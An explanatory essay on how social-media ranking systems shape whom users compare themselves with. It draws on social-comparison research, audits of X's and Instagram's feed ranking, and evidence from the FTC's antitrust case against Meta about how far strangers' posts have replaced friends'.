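# How recommendation algorithms choose whom users compare themselves with

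## What is a reference group, and how can a feed supply one?

A reference group is the set of people against whom a person judges their own looks, income, ability or success. It has long been made up of relatives, neighbours, classmates and colleagues, along with a few famous people from magazines and television. Social media feeds now add to it. A feed is a stream of posts that a platform's software picks and orders for each user, usually by engagement ranking, which puts first the posts that the software predicts the user is most likely to watch, like, share or comment on. Many posts come from people the user does not know and never asked to see. A common worry is that these people are better looking and richer than those users would otherwise see, and that users judge themselves more harshly as a result.

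A sixteen-year-old opens an app and scrolls through forty posts from her classmates about haircuts, birthday dinners and driving tests. She is about as good-looking and well off as the average girl there. Then she switches to the recommended videos and watches forty posts by strangers, several with professional lighting and one with a very large kitchen. If she then thinks she is plain and poor, it is because she has compared herself with different people, since she is as good-looking and well off as she was before. But she may have watched the strangers as she would watch a film, and still compare herself with her classmates.

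### Whom people choose, and whom they run into

In 1954 the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to find out how able they are and whether their opinions are right. They use an objective test where one exists, as a runner uses a stopwatch. Where none exists, as with being pretty or successful, they compare themselves with other people. With abilities, Festinger thought, people also feel pressure to improve, because they value doing better. He also held that people are less inclined to compare themselves with someone the wider the gap between them, so a beginner at chess does not measure himself against the masters. This preference for comparison with similar people is called the similarity hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds for feeds, it limits the harm from comparison, since a girl would discount a model's face much as the beginner discounts a master's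 game.

Early experiments supported Festinger's claim that people prefer to compare their abilities with those of similar, slightly better others. But Zell and Alicke (2010), in *The Local Dominance Effect in Self-Evaluation*, point out that Festinger imagined people choosing whom to compare themselves with, whereas most comparisons happen without being sought. They cite an experiment by Gilbert, Giesler and Morris (1995) in which people kept comparing their scores with another student's even when they knew that the student had an obvious advantage or disadvantage. Ring lights and retouching filters give strangers in feeds similar advantages, so the similarity hypothesis needs to be tested on those strangers rather than assumed to hold or fail.

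Herbert Hyman coined the term "reference group" in a 1942 monograph on how people appraise their own status. The sociologist Robert Merton later generalized the idea to cover how people use the values or standards of other individuals and groups to judge themselves and the world. In *Reflections on Reference Groups*, Hyman (1960) complained that his colleagues studied groups as sources of attitudes, as when students pick up the politics of their college, but neglected how people use groups to appraise themselves. The worry about feeds is about this second use, in which people judge themselves by comparison with others.

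Over half of Hyman's original subjects had judged their status against particular individuals rather than a category such as "other lawyers". A comparison target is a particular person with whom someone compares themselves. Hyman insisted that such people could be far away and personally unknown, so a stranger in a feed can be one. He also insisted that researchers must establish a reference group by evidence, not infer it from a person's surroundings. By that rule, a list of the accounts in the girl's feed is not enough to establish her reference group.

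The classic demonstration of why the choice of group matters comes from the US Army in the Second World War. According to Harvard Magazine (2019), the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked enlisted men whether a soldier with ability had a good chance of promotion. Men in the air corps, where promotion came quickly, were more pessimistic than men in the military police, where it came slowly. Stouffer's explanation was relative deprivation, the sense of being worse off than some particular others, whatever one has in absolute terms. An airman still waiting for promotion had promoted men all around him. This explanation is persuasive, though the promotion question did not cover whom the soldiers were comparing themselves with.

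In 1966, the British sociologist W. G. Runciman divided relative deprivation into two kinds. People feel egoistic deprivation when they compare themselves with other members of their own group, and they feel fraternal deprivation when they compare their group with another. Fraternal deprivation has more to do with unrest and politics. The argument about looks and lifestyle on social media is mostly about egoistic deprivation, though a feed can blur who belongs to one's own group.

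### Upward, downward, and what follows

An upward comparison is with someone who seems better off on the trait being compared, and a downward comparison is with someone who seems worse off. The direction depends on the trait, so a girl may compare upward with a classmate on looks and downward with the same classmate on maths.

Upward and downward comparisons can each produce contrast or assimilation. In an upward comparison, contrast means feeling worse because the other person is better off, and assimilation means feeling better because one identifies with them. Morina (2021), in *Comparisons Inform Me Who I Am*, describes contrast as a shift in self-evaluation away from the other person, and assimilation as a shift toward them. He also summarises a 2018 review by Gerber and colleagues of 145 publications, which found that people generally chose upward targets over downward ones and that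 the usual result was contrast. Contrast was strongest with local standards and weaker when people had been thinking about similarities beforehand. It is therefore the sensible default guess for how a feed full of better-off people affects users who compare themselves with them.

Many viewers may not compare themselves with the people in their feeds. Morina warns that seeing social information does not always lead to comparison, and that a change in mood is poor evidence of what comparison took place. *Agency and Communion in Social Comparison* (2020) reports that roughly half of spontaneous everyday comparisons are mainly about who stands higher, while the other half are about who is similar or different, as with religious beliefs.

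### The same person in a different pond

Schools give better evidence than the airmen on whether a different group would change the same person's self-judgement, because the airmen differed from the military police in more than the people around them. Pupils of equal measured ability think less of their academic ability when their schoolmates are high achievers, which is called the frog-pond or big-fish-little-pond effect. *Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect* reports the effect in over 65 countries. Comparison with classmates seems to explain much of it. When Huguet and colleagues (2009) took account of where pupils thought they stood in their class, the effect was no longer statistically significant. However, pupils are not assigned to schools at random, so those with equal scores at weak and strong schools may differ in ways the test misses.

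Alicke, Zell and Bloom (2010), in *Mere Categorization and the Frog-Pond Effect*, removed that doubt by assigning people to groups at random. They brought 100 students into the laboratory, ten at a time, and had them draw letters from a hat to form two groups of five. Everyone watched video clips, guessed who was lying, and then received the same invented score, 9 out of 15. Some students learned that they ranked 5th of the ten in the room but last in their own five. Others learned that they ranked 6th of the ten but first in their five. The students in 6th place rated themselves higher than those in 5th place, at 5.70 compared with 4.78 on a seven-point scale. Students who heard only their rank among the ten gave ratings in between, 5.33 for 5th and 5.00 for 6th.

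The sample is small, but the design is clean, and the groups were nearly meaningless. A later study by Zell and Lesick, described by the British Psychological Society, found a larger effect for people who did extremely well in very low-ranked groups or extremely badly in very high-ranked ones. In these experiments, the experimenter told each student their rank and their group. A feed has no such announcement, so the girl with her phone has to work out for herself whether she and these people are in the same group at all.

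Zell and Alicke see the frog-pond effect as one case of local dominance, a wider pattern in which a few nearby individuals outweigh better information about large populations. In their experiments, being best or worst of five influenced people's self-ratings more than their standing in a population of over 1,500. It is not obvious what this implies for the strangers a feed recommends. Part of the pattern may be that people respond more to individuals than to statistics, and since a feed shows individuals, strangers in it could have a similar influence. But Zell and Alicke's own explanation emphasizes the peers people live and compete with, which suggests that a distant stranger should matter less than a classmate. These peers need not be close friends. Wouters and colleagues (2013) found that the achievement of the whole class lowered pupils' academic self-image more than the achievement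 of their friends did.

### What a feed controls and what it does not

A feed differs from a classroom in another respect. It can show some people far more often than others. Call the average level of a trait among the people a feed shows, weighted by how often the viewer sees each of them, the exposure average. If person *i* has level $x_i$ on the trait and appears $w_i$ times, then

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

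A platform can raise $E$ without adding anybody new by showing the better-off people more often. In *Evaluating One Performance Among Others*, Chambers and Windschitl (2009) tested whether such repetition matters. They gave 138 women a sham test of judging people's ages and told each of them that she had scored 10 and then 11 out of 20. Each then watched a videotape of other students taking the test. Two versions of the tape showed the same mix of two better and two worse performers, so in both the viewer ranked third of five and the four performers averaged 10.5. One version showed the better pair twice each and the worse pair once each, which made the average score on screen 11.67. The other did the reverse, for an average of 9.33.

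Women who saw more of the better pair rated themselves much lower relative to the people on the tape, by about one and a half standard deviations. The effect held among those who correctly remembered how many people had beaten them. So the exposure average can shift a self-judgement even when the viewer's rank stays fixed and the viewer knows it. But the experiment detected no difference between the two groups in how good the women thought they were at judging ages in general, how satisfied they were with their scores, or how many of 100 other students they expected to beat.

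In a further experiment, 341 students judged someone else, a woman called Tracy, on a memory task. They thought less of her when they heard three better performers twice each than when they heard four once each, so repetition mattered more than her rank. The repetition also affected their estimates of how many of 100 other students she would beat. The effect shrank when the experimenters told them to think carefully about how many people had done better, which most people don't do when they scroll.

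The level of a trait that a person in fact uses to judge themselves is the comparison standard, and it can sit well away from the exposure average. Morina lists some of its other ingredients: how one used to look, how one hopes to look, how one thinks people of one's age ought to look. As a rough sketch, write the standard as

$$S = \lambda E + (1-\lambda)O$$

where $O$ stands for all the other sources, offline acquaintances included, and $\lambda$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the viewer gives to the feed. The platform sets $E$. The viewer, mostly without deliberating, sets $\lambda$. If the girl treats the recommended videos as a film, her $\lambda$ is near zero and the strangers can be as beautiful as they like. The sketch also assumes that people average what they see. Morina describes a rival family of models in which people draw on a few examples that come easily to mind, and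 then one striking face might count for more than the other thirty-nine.

### Friends, follows and strangers

An account that doesn't belong to a friend isn't necessarily an influencer's, though arguments about feeds often conflate the two. The friend graph is the network of people a user knows and has connected with on a platform. The follow graph is wider and includes every account the user has chosen to follow, such as those of celebrities and brands. The interest graph is a system's estimate of which content will engage the user, whoever posted it. Posts from accounts the user has friended or followed are called connected content, and all other posts are unconnected content.

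An influencer is someone who is not a traditional celebrity but has a large online following and is often paid to promote products. Influencers can be friends or strangers, and users may see their posts with or without following them. If the girl follows a film star, his posts are connected content from someone who is neither her friend nor an influencer. A retired plumber with ninety followers whose clip reaches her through the interest graph is a stranger but not an influencer. The classmate with 200,000 followers and a make-up contract is both a friend and an influencer. A falling share of friends' posts therefore does not show that influencers have replaced them. Nor does it show that the software is responsible, since users can choose to follow more stars themselves. A feed favours prominent strangers over others only if something else is at work, such as popularity bias, a recommender's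 tendency to give already popular posts or accounts more exposure than users' tastes alone would, and even then the popular people it shows need not be beautiful or rich.

For "algorithms raise the standard" to be true of some trait, four things have to hold.

1. Ranking changes who appears, compared with what the same user would have seen without it. Changes that users make by following different accounts do not count.
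2. The people whom ranking brings forward stand higher on the trait than the people they displace, so that the exposure average goes up.
3. Viewers take those people as comparison targets, and on that trait. Admiring someone's jokes does nothing to a standard for looks.
4. The comparisons move the standard that viewers go on using, beyond a passing verdict about the people on the screen.

Each of the four links can hold without the next, and strong evidence for one does not make up for missing evidence for another. An experiment that changes the feed's ranking and then measures the standard users compare themselves with would test all four together, but a null result would not show which one had failed. Whether users feel worse is a separate question, because a higher standard hurts only when contrast is stronger than assimilation.

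## How does a ranking system decide whose posts a person sees?

The exposure average depends on which people a feed shows and how often. When a user opens a feed, the platform gathers posts it could show, predicts what the user would do with each one, combines those predictions into a score for each post, and then filters and orders the posts. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced this process together from research papers, company documents and leaks. He concluded that the major platforms' systems are far more alike than different.

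X has published much of its code, which lets outsiders examine its system unusually closely, whereas Meta describes its systems in words. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. X published a rewritten system in January 2026, and its notes to the May update list the steps from the first search to the finished feed (X, 2026).

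### Gathering the candidates

Scoring every post on a platform for every user would take far too long, so the software first narrows them to a short list. In the X code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, the list has about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 sources that search among everyone else's posts. Instagram uses separate systems for followed accounts and for everyone else. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks about 700 posts from followed accounts, about 500 of which then receive a score. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a system that draws on public posts from across Instagram.

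Because the public pool is so much larger, strangers' posts can rank near the top even if they interest the user less, on average, than friends' posts do. Suppose that predicted interest follows a bell curve with the same spread in both pools, and that the average stranger's post is one standard deviation below the average friend's. The best of 300 posts by friends will typically be about 2.9 standard deviations above the friends' average. The best of a million posts by strangers will typically be about 4.9 above the strangers' average, or 3.9 above the friends'. Real searches won't always find the best post, but a user who sees only the top of a combined list will still see many strangers unless the platform limits how many it shows.

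Some of the people in the pool may not exist. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that a "nearly infinite universe" of personalized content, made with Meta's image and video models, would soon appear alongside posts from friends and from creators the user doesn't follow.

### Predicting what the user will do

For each candidate post, the software estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X lists fifteen. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing, enlarging a photo, visiting the author's profile or lingering on the post. The other four, which are signs of dislike, are tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. Instagram's predictions for followed accounts include how long the user will spend on the author's profile and whether they will send the post in a direct message.

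The estimates come mostly from records of what people did before. Collaborative filtering, the classic technique, predicts a user's response to a post from the responses of other users with similar records. Amazon used an early form in the late 1990s, recommending what other buyers of the same product had also bought. A later form, matrix factorization, starts from a huge table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a mark wherever a user has responded to an item. Most of the cells are empty. The software gives each user $u$ a list of numbers $a_u$ and each item $p$ a list $b_p$, and adjusts them until multiplying the lists together roughly reproduces the marks that it has:

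$$\hat r_{up} = \sum_d a_{ud}\, b_{pd}$$

The software then uses the same sum to fill the empty cells. If position $d$ in the lists happens to reflect how funny a video is, then $b_{pd}$ is high for funny videos and $a_{ud}$ is high for people who like them. Nobody has to label that position "funny", and the software needs no information about who the users are.

Factorizing the whole table is impractical with billions of posts, but X now uses a related calculation to find posts by strangers. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of numbers. The software then retrieves the posts whose lists give the largest product with the user's.

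### Who counts as similar

"Similar" here means similar in behaviour. The sixteen-year-old's closest match could be a retired dentist on another continent who watches the same baking clips and make-up tutorials. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives an example from earlier work by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in which it may be more useful for a system to group users by their recent purchase of a novelty sweater than by age or gender. Groups formed this way need not match any group that people would recognize or feel they belong to.

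Age, income and circumstances can still influence which posts a person sees. Platforms use age, gender, language and location, particularly when a user has just joined and they have little other data. These facts matter much less once the platform has recorded more of the user's behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Such a record can also reveal demographics that nobody entered. Some Black Netflix users complained that the service seemed to choose film thumbnails by race, although Netflix said it did not ask for users' race. Where rich and poor teenagers watch different things, a system that matches on taste will also partly match on income.

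But even if the software matched the girl perfectly on age and income, it would be matching her with other viewers. It predicts her clicks from those of the dentist and her other statistical neighbours, who may never appear in her feed themselves, and shows her the people they liked to watch. If 100,000 people with her tastes watched a 28-year-old millionaire show off a kitchen, the system is likely to show her the millionaire. It may also show her other sixteen-year-olds, if people with her tastes watch them. Festinger thought that people look for others close to them in ability, but collaborative filtering does not test how close the person on the screen is to the viewer in looks, money or anything else.

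Other people's responses also affect a post's ranking more directly. Meta says an Instagram post appears higher if many people have interacted with it positively, which is one way popularity bias can enter the ranking.

### Turning predictions into a score

Next, the software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results. For user $u$ and post $p$,

$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{action}_k \mid u, p)$$

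The weight $w_k$ expresses how much the platform values action $k$. Actions that show interest have positive weights, while blocking and reporting have negative ones. X's notes give this same formula. The sum can also include terms that are not probabilities of an action, such as the expected viewing time or a penalty for likely clickbait.

Suppose the girl follows a classmate who has posted a slightly blurry clip of a birthday dinner, and a stranger has posted a well-lit tour of a large new kitchen. The weights and probabilities below are illustrative, though the weights for likes, comments and shares match those in a simplified formula that Brown reproduces.

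| Action | Illustrative weight | Probability, classmate's clip | Probability, stranger's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Watch to the end | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Tap "not interested" | −10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **1.42** | **2.16** |

The software correctly predicts that the girl is far more likely to like and comment on her classmate's clip. It still ranks the stranger's tour higher because she is twice as likely to watch the whole tour, and watching contributes most of the score. The score doesn't directly reward good lighting, so polish helps the stranger only if people with the girl's habits watch polished videos for longer.

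Platforms can also adjust the scores. The X code that Bekavac and Mayer audited by default multiplied the score of any post from outside the user's network by 0.75. That would cut the stranger's score to 1.62, which is still higher than the classmate's. But if a comment also counted 27 times as much as a like, as a reply did in weights that X published in 2023, the classmate would outscore the stranger by 2.38 to 1.80. The girl would then see a different person first, even though her habits hadn't changed. In 2018 Facebook went further and adjusted scores by how close the user was to the poster. Narayanan reads this as a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family, even if it meant somewhat less immediate engagement.

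The weights X uses now therefore matter, but its September 2025 release does not include them. The release names thirty weights and sets them all to zero, and X fills in the real values when the system runs. An outsider can see which actions the system predicts, but not which of them raise a post's score.

### Filtering and ordering

Before scoring posts, X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. After scoring, it removes spam and violent material. Platforms can also set rules that demote posts after scoring. A rule that demoted people judged unattractive would be separate from the prediction of engagement.

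X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that a single account does not fill the feed. This limits how often one stranger appears but not how many similar strangers do, so it would not lower the scores of forty videos by forty different fashion models. In its main scoring step, X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a post's predicted engagement does not depend on whether the rest of the feed is full of similar people. Nothing in X's list of steps calculates the exposure average for looks or wealth, which is a by-product of thousands of separate scores.

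An unranked feed would also have an exposure average. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that without ranking, the accounts that post most would take over the feed, and that businesses post much more than ordinary people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram chief shares algorithm insights and posting tips*). Mosseri has an interest in defending ranking, but he is right about how a chronological feed works. It gives each followed account space in proportion to how often it posts, so a user who follows three friends and one busy fashion brand may see mostly the brand's models.

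Even after the scores are final, the order of posts affects which ones get attention. Chan, Saha and colleagues tested this in *The Ranking Effect* (2025) with 585 Reddit users in the United States. They used screenshots of ten posts from r/popular, Reddit's page of trending posts, and rotated the order so that the same post appeared at the top for some participants and further down for others. For each of three sets of posts, participants had two minutes to select one to three that they wanted to read more about.

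The odds of a post being selected were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the page than in first place. Participants picked the top post 628 times and the post in each of the bottom five places 411 times on average, about a third fewer. Only 27 of the 585 participants named position as a reason for their choices. Position made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post. An interest in the post's topic raised the odds of selection by about 40%, and regular visits to the Reddit community it came from roughly doubled them.

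Because the posts' positions were rotated at random, the experiment is good evidence that position itself draws attention, at least on a page of ten posts. The effect could be larger in a live feed, because participants could see all ten posts, whereas people often close an app before they reach the lower ones. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. A classmate whose clip ranks low enough may add nothing to the exposure average, even though the girl follows her. The experiment applies less well to full-screen video apps, which show one post at a time instead of a page to choose from.

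### How a feed can select comparison targets without measuring comparison

X's list of actions does not include comparing oneself with the author, but the system can still favor posts that prompt comparison. Suppose the girl watches the kitchen tour for twelve seconds. She may be enjoying it, wondering why her own family's kitchen is so shabby, or looking away to answer her mother. Brown makes the general point that viewing time cannot distinguish between such cases. The software records twelve seconds in each case, and the girl becomes more likely to see another kitchen tour.

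If comparing themselves with someone makes people linger, enlarge the photo or visit the profile, a system that rewards those actions will tend to show them more people who prompt comparison, even if its score doesn't measure comparison. YouTube's ranking once had a similar side effect. Before 2012, it ranked videos by the chance that users would click on them. Sexualized thumbnails then became ubiquitous, according to Narayanan, and YouTube switched to predicted watch time. Uploaders had learned what got clicks, so the ranking changed what people made as well as what they saw.

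If users scrolled quickly past posts by people who made them feel plain, or tapped "not interested", the same formula would rank those people's posts lower. Users could plausibly react this way or engage with the posts instead, and one user might do both on different days. The formula shows only that a platform can select comparison targets without intending to or measuring whether it does.

### Language models and topic controls

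During 2026, Meta changed the information its systems have about a post before anyone reacts to it. By July, a large language model was analysing every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels (its short-video section) on dimensions "from topics to tone", finance chief Susan Li told investors, and ranking systems can use the results. One of the predictions Meta lists for recommended posts is how informative a post is, which draws on a quality signal produced entirely by a language model.

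This reduces the need to wait for clicks. New posts are also reaching people sooner because of faster infrastructure and better modelling of new videos, according to Li. She said that over half of the recommended content in Instagram's main feed was less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. A video by an unknown person may now reach strangers sooner, which could weaken the advantage of accounts that are already popular. The same changes could also help the system find new videos that resemble past successes. Meta has not published anything that shows which effect is larger.

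In principle, a model that can label a post's tone could also label expensive interiors or heavily retouched faces. A platform could then measure the average level of wealth or attractiveness in the posts a person sees, and lower it. The predictions and signals that Meta has published for Instagram include no such labels.

Instagram has also given users some control over topics. Its Your Algorithm feature shows users the topics that the system has inferred from their activity and lets them edit the list. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram began testing the feature on Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. By July, users could also write requests in ordinary language, and Facebook had a similar tool called Shape Your Feed. Meta reported over 80% retention among people who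 use Shape Your Feed, but that figure doesn't show how many people use it or how much their feeds change.

Choosing topics also gives a user little control over whom she compares herself with. The girl can remove make-up from her list and keep baking, but the baking videos may come from the same sort of large kitchen. A written request for "ordinary people's kitchens" would be closer to what she needs, if she thinks to make it and the system can act on it. She can also switch to the Following view, which shows posts from accounts she follows, newest first, without recommendations. That removes the strangers, but she will still see any film stars and fashion brands she follows.

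## How far have strangers replaced friends, and did ranking cause it?

The best public figures on how much people still see of their friends come from an antitrust case. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta answered that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube, because people mostly use all four to watch videos by strangers. The time people spend on friends' posts therefore became evidence, and Meta had a reason to want that figure to be low. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Key Excerpts*.

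### The fall in friends' share

In January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time viewing friends' content, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). In the 2010s, both apps had mainly shown friends' posts. Users now spend much of their time on the apps watching Reels, short videos that Meta's software recommends.

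| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on friends' content, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share over two years | down almost a quarter | down more than a third |
| Change in the share of time on Reels over two years | more than doubled | more than tripled |
| Friends' original posts, as a share of posts seen in the main feed | under 15% | 5% |

Another Meta document put friends' share of posts in Facebook's feed at 25%, possibly because that figure included posts that friends had reshared. The lower figure is more useful for studying whom users compare themselves with, because a friend who reshares a film star's holiday video is showing the user the film star's life rather than her own.

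The two-year changes imply that friends' content took about 22% of Facebook time and 11% of Instagram time in early 2023. Such falls look steep, but they do little to the exposure average. Suppose friends make up a share $s$ of what a user sees, and the average level of some trait is $\bar x_F$ among friends and $\bar x_O$ among everyone else. Then

$$E = s\,\bar x_F + (1-s)\,\bar x_O$$

If $s$ falls from 11% to 7%, $E$ moves by only 4% of the gap between the two groups. An earlier fall from, say, 60% to 11% would have moved it by 49% of the gap. So if replacing friends with strangers changed Instagram's exposure average, most of that change had probably happened by 2023. Since then, changes in which strangers appear could have affected the average far more.

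People spend more than 70% of their TikTok time on the For You page, a feed of videos that the software picks by interest. Friends' videos can appear there too, so the figure doesn't measure time spent watching strangers. But TikTok's main feed was never built on friends, and a TikTok executive testified that hardly anyone used the Friends tab three years after the app added it. If TikTok replaced friends, it did so by drawing people away from other apps. Young adults cut their Facebook time by a quarter as TikTok grew.

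In an August 2026 brief answering the FTC's appeal, Meta again put friends' posts at under 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC’s monopoly case fails* (2026). The FTC's argument on appeal does not change these figures. It argues that the court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*.

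### What the other 93% contains

Only part of the other 93% of Instagram time goes to strangers. Some goes to accounts that users chose to follow but whose owners are not their friends, such as film stars, shops and newspapers. These accounts can fill much of a feed. Meta found in 2020 that celebrities supplied almost half of what Instagram users saw. The rest of the time goes to advertisements and recommended posts from accounts the user never followed.

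The court found that Americans spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, which it classed as entirely unconnected content. By that classification, recommended posts from strangers take up between half and 93% of Instagram time. Facebook's figures don't set a similar minimum, because Reels is the most-used part of the app but may take up less than half of users' time. Classing all Reels as unconnected is crude, because a classmate can post a Reel too. In *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025), the FTC calls Meta's definition of friends' content overly restrictive and points out that even under that definition, users of both apps saw dozens of friends' items a day.

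Advertisements deserve more attention than they usually get in discussions of comparison, because they also show people. According to the FTC, advertisements' share of posts in Facebook's feed more than tripled between 2014 and January 2025. Meta auctions the advertising slots and is more likely to show an advertisement to someone it expects to be interested, so a girl who lingers on make-up tutorials will probably also see make-up advertisements featuring professional models. Users don't try very hard to avoid advertisements. When Facebook removed all of them for a small group, the group spent only 7% more time on the app.

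### A British count

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published a more recent count in *Revealed* (2026). In fieldwork for it that ended in February 2026, the polling firm Survation asked 1,000 people in the UK to classify the top four posts in the feed they used most (Instagram, Facebook, X, Bluesky or TikTok). They classified 18% of the posts as coming from someone they knew, 35% as coming from influencers, public figures or recommendations, and 29% as coming from advertisers and brands. On TikTok and X, only one post in ten came from friends and family.

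IPPR announced that users saw twice as much content from strangers as from friends and family. The 35% category doesn't quite support that, because it includes posts from both a footballer the user has followed for years and an unknown plumber whose clip the software recommended. Posts from brands are mixed in the same way, because some people follow shops. Nobody checked the users' classifications, and a user may not recognize a paid promotion or remember whom they follow.

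Friends supplied 24% of the first posts in a feed but only 14% of the fourth, according to Altiorem's *Stuck on you*, a summary of IPPR's full report. Someone who scrolls through forty posts may therefore see a smaller share of posts from friends than IPPR's 18%. This could explain part of the gap between that figure and the 5% for Instagram's feed in the United States, although the two also differ in country, apps and definitions. IPPR's single survey cannot show a trend, but it does support the broad finding that friends are a minority in the feed, without relying on Meta's own records.

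### Did friends stop posting, or did platforms stop showing them?

IPPR's full report, *Stuck on you*, blames the platforms. It calls feeds "sticky", meaning designed to hold attention, and argues that they show influencers because users watch them for longer, feel close to them and are more likely to buy what they promote. This fits what is known about ranking formulas, which favour posts that users are predicted to watch. But the survey cannot test the argument, because a count of who appears in a feed would be the same whether the platform passed over friends' posts or had none to show.

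Boasberg concluded that friends' posts had become scarce largely because friends post less. He relied partly on internal Meta documents, in which Instagram staff judged it "unlikely" that ranking explained the falling share of posts from friends and wrote that they were running out of such posts to show. Boasberg and the FTC also quoted from the same page of a Facebook presentation, which the FTC dates to October 2021. Boasberg cited the staff's view that it was "almost impossible" to show more friends' posts while public posting kept falling. The FTC cited the staff's finding that users wanted more posts from friends, and from a wider range of friends. Both can be true, since users can want more posts from friends even as those friends post less.

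Boasberg's history of the change nevertheless gives recommendation a large part. He named six causes:

1. Smartphone ownership rose from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and people took to keeping up with friends in group chats.
2. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for people to watch video anywhere.
3. AI systems became able to search billions of posts for the ones that would most interest each user.
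4. Friend lists went stale, so that long-time users saw updates from people they had once met at summer camp.
5. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and took users' time, and Meta copied it by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.
6. Social norms turned against posting in public.

The AI systems on this list find and rank posts by strangers, and TikTok was a serious rival because it had such systems. So in the court's explanation, ranking helped cause the shift from friends to strangers, rather than just filling the space left when friends stopped posting.

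The legal question was also narrower than the question of whether ranking caused strangers to replace friends. The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' content, as a monopolist can get away with doing, and Boasberg replied that Meta had no reason to hide posts that would keep users coming back. That is a good answer to a charge of deliberate suppression, but a ranking system can displace friends' posts without anyone trying to suppress them, as when it scores a stranger's kitchen tour above a classmate's birthday dinner.

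Both explanations can hold at once. Take the earlier example, in which 300 posts by friends compete with a million by strangers that are less interesting on average. If a feed showed only the 100 most interesting posts, about 99 would come from strangers, even if friends were posting as much as ever. If the friends then posted a tenth as often, they would get about one place in 1,000 instead of one in 100. Real feeds give friends more prominence than this. In IPPR's survey, friends appeared most often at the very top, which is not what one would expect if the software ranked their posts low.

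The FTC's evidence shows that Meta also chose to move its feeds away from friends. The time each user spent on feeds and stories had levelled off on Facebook by 2017 and on Instagram by early 2018, before TikTok was an important rival. Strangers supplied billions of items a day, far more than friends could, and Meta set up projects to shift its feeds toward public content. Boasberg stressed that Reels carried fewer advertisements and cost Meta revenue at first, so he saw the shift as a response to what users wanted. Even if he is right about the motive, a post from a stranger the user doesn't follow reaches the main feed only if Meta's software recommends it, someone reshares it, or someone pays to promote it. Recommendation therefore directly brought strangers' posts into the feed, but it is only one of several reasons users see fewer posts from friends.

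Mosseri, Instagram's head, wrote in June 2026 that personal moments had moved to stories and private messages for good and that recommendations "filled that gap", according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. He conceded that choosing whom to follow had "quietly stopped working" as a way for people to shape their feeds. Switching off the ranking would not bring back friends' posts, since a chronological feed favours whoever posts most.

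### What happened when Meta changed the mix

In one experiment, the court reports, Meta raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some users' Facebook feeds and lowered it by 20% in others'. Time on Facebook hardly changed in either group. Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, testified that people who got more friends' content visited less, according to Feiner, a reporter who covered the trial.

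Boasberg took the result as a sign that users don't really want more of their friends, whatever they tell surveys. The result also shows, though he did not draw this conclusion, that ranking was holding back some friends' posts. Facebook could not have raised friends' content by 20% if the supply had run out completely. The change was small, though. In a feed where friends supply 15% of posts, a 20% increase brings them to 18%, and users may not notice three more posts in every hundred. If the time spent really didn't change, Facebook could also have shown somewhat more friends' posts without losing much of users' time.

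In the other experiment, a holdout test, Instagram gave Reels to most users and withheld it from a control group. Users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that no other feature in his 17 years at the company had nearly as large an effect. A similar test on Facebook gave similar results.

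This is strong evidence that Reels hold people's attention, but weaker evidence that people prefer strangers to friends, because Reels introduced strangers, short video and a new full-screen format at the same time. The test doesn't show how much users would have watched if their friends had made equally good videos.

Friends' share of a user's viewing time can fall even if she spends as long on their posts as before. A user might spend 40 minutes a day on Instagram, four of them on friends' posts. If Reels raises her total by 48%, to about 59 minutes, and she still spends four minutes on friends' posts, their share drops from 10% to under 7%. The FTC argued that this is roughly what happened, since Reels mostly added time and did not materially reduce the use of feeds and stories. The court's evidence that public posting fell suggests that time on friends' posts may have shrunk as well.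 Friends' share alone doesn't show whether it did. The exposure average changes with that share, but a viewer who compares herself mainly with a few classmates she knows may care more about whether she still sees them.

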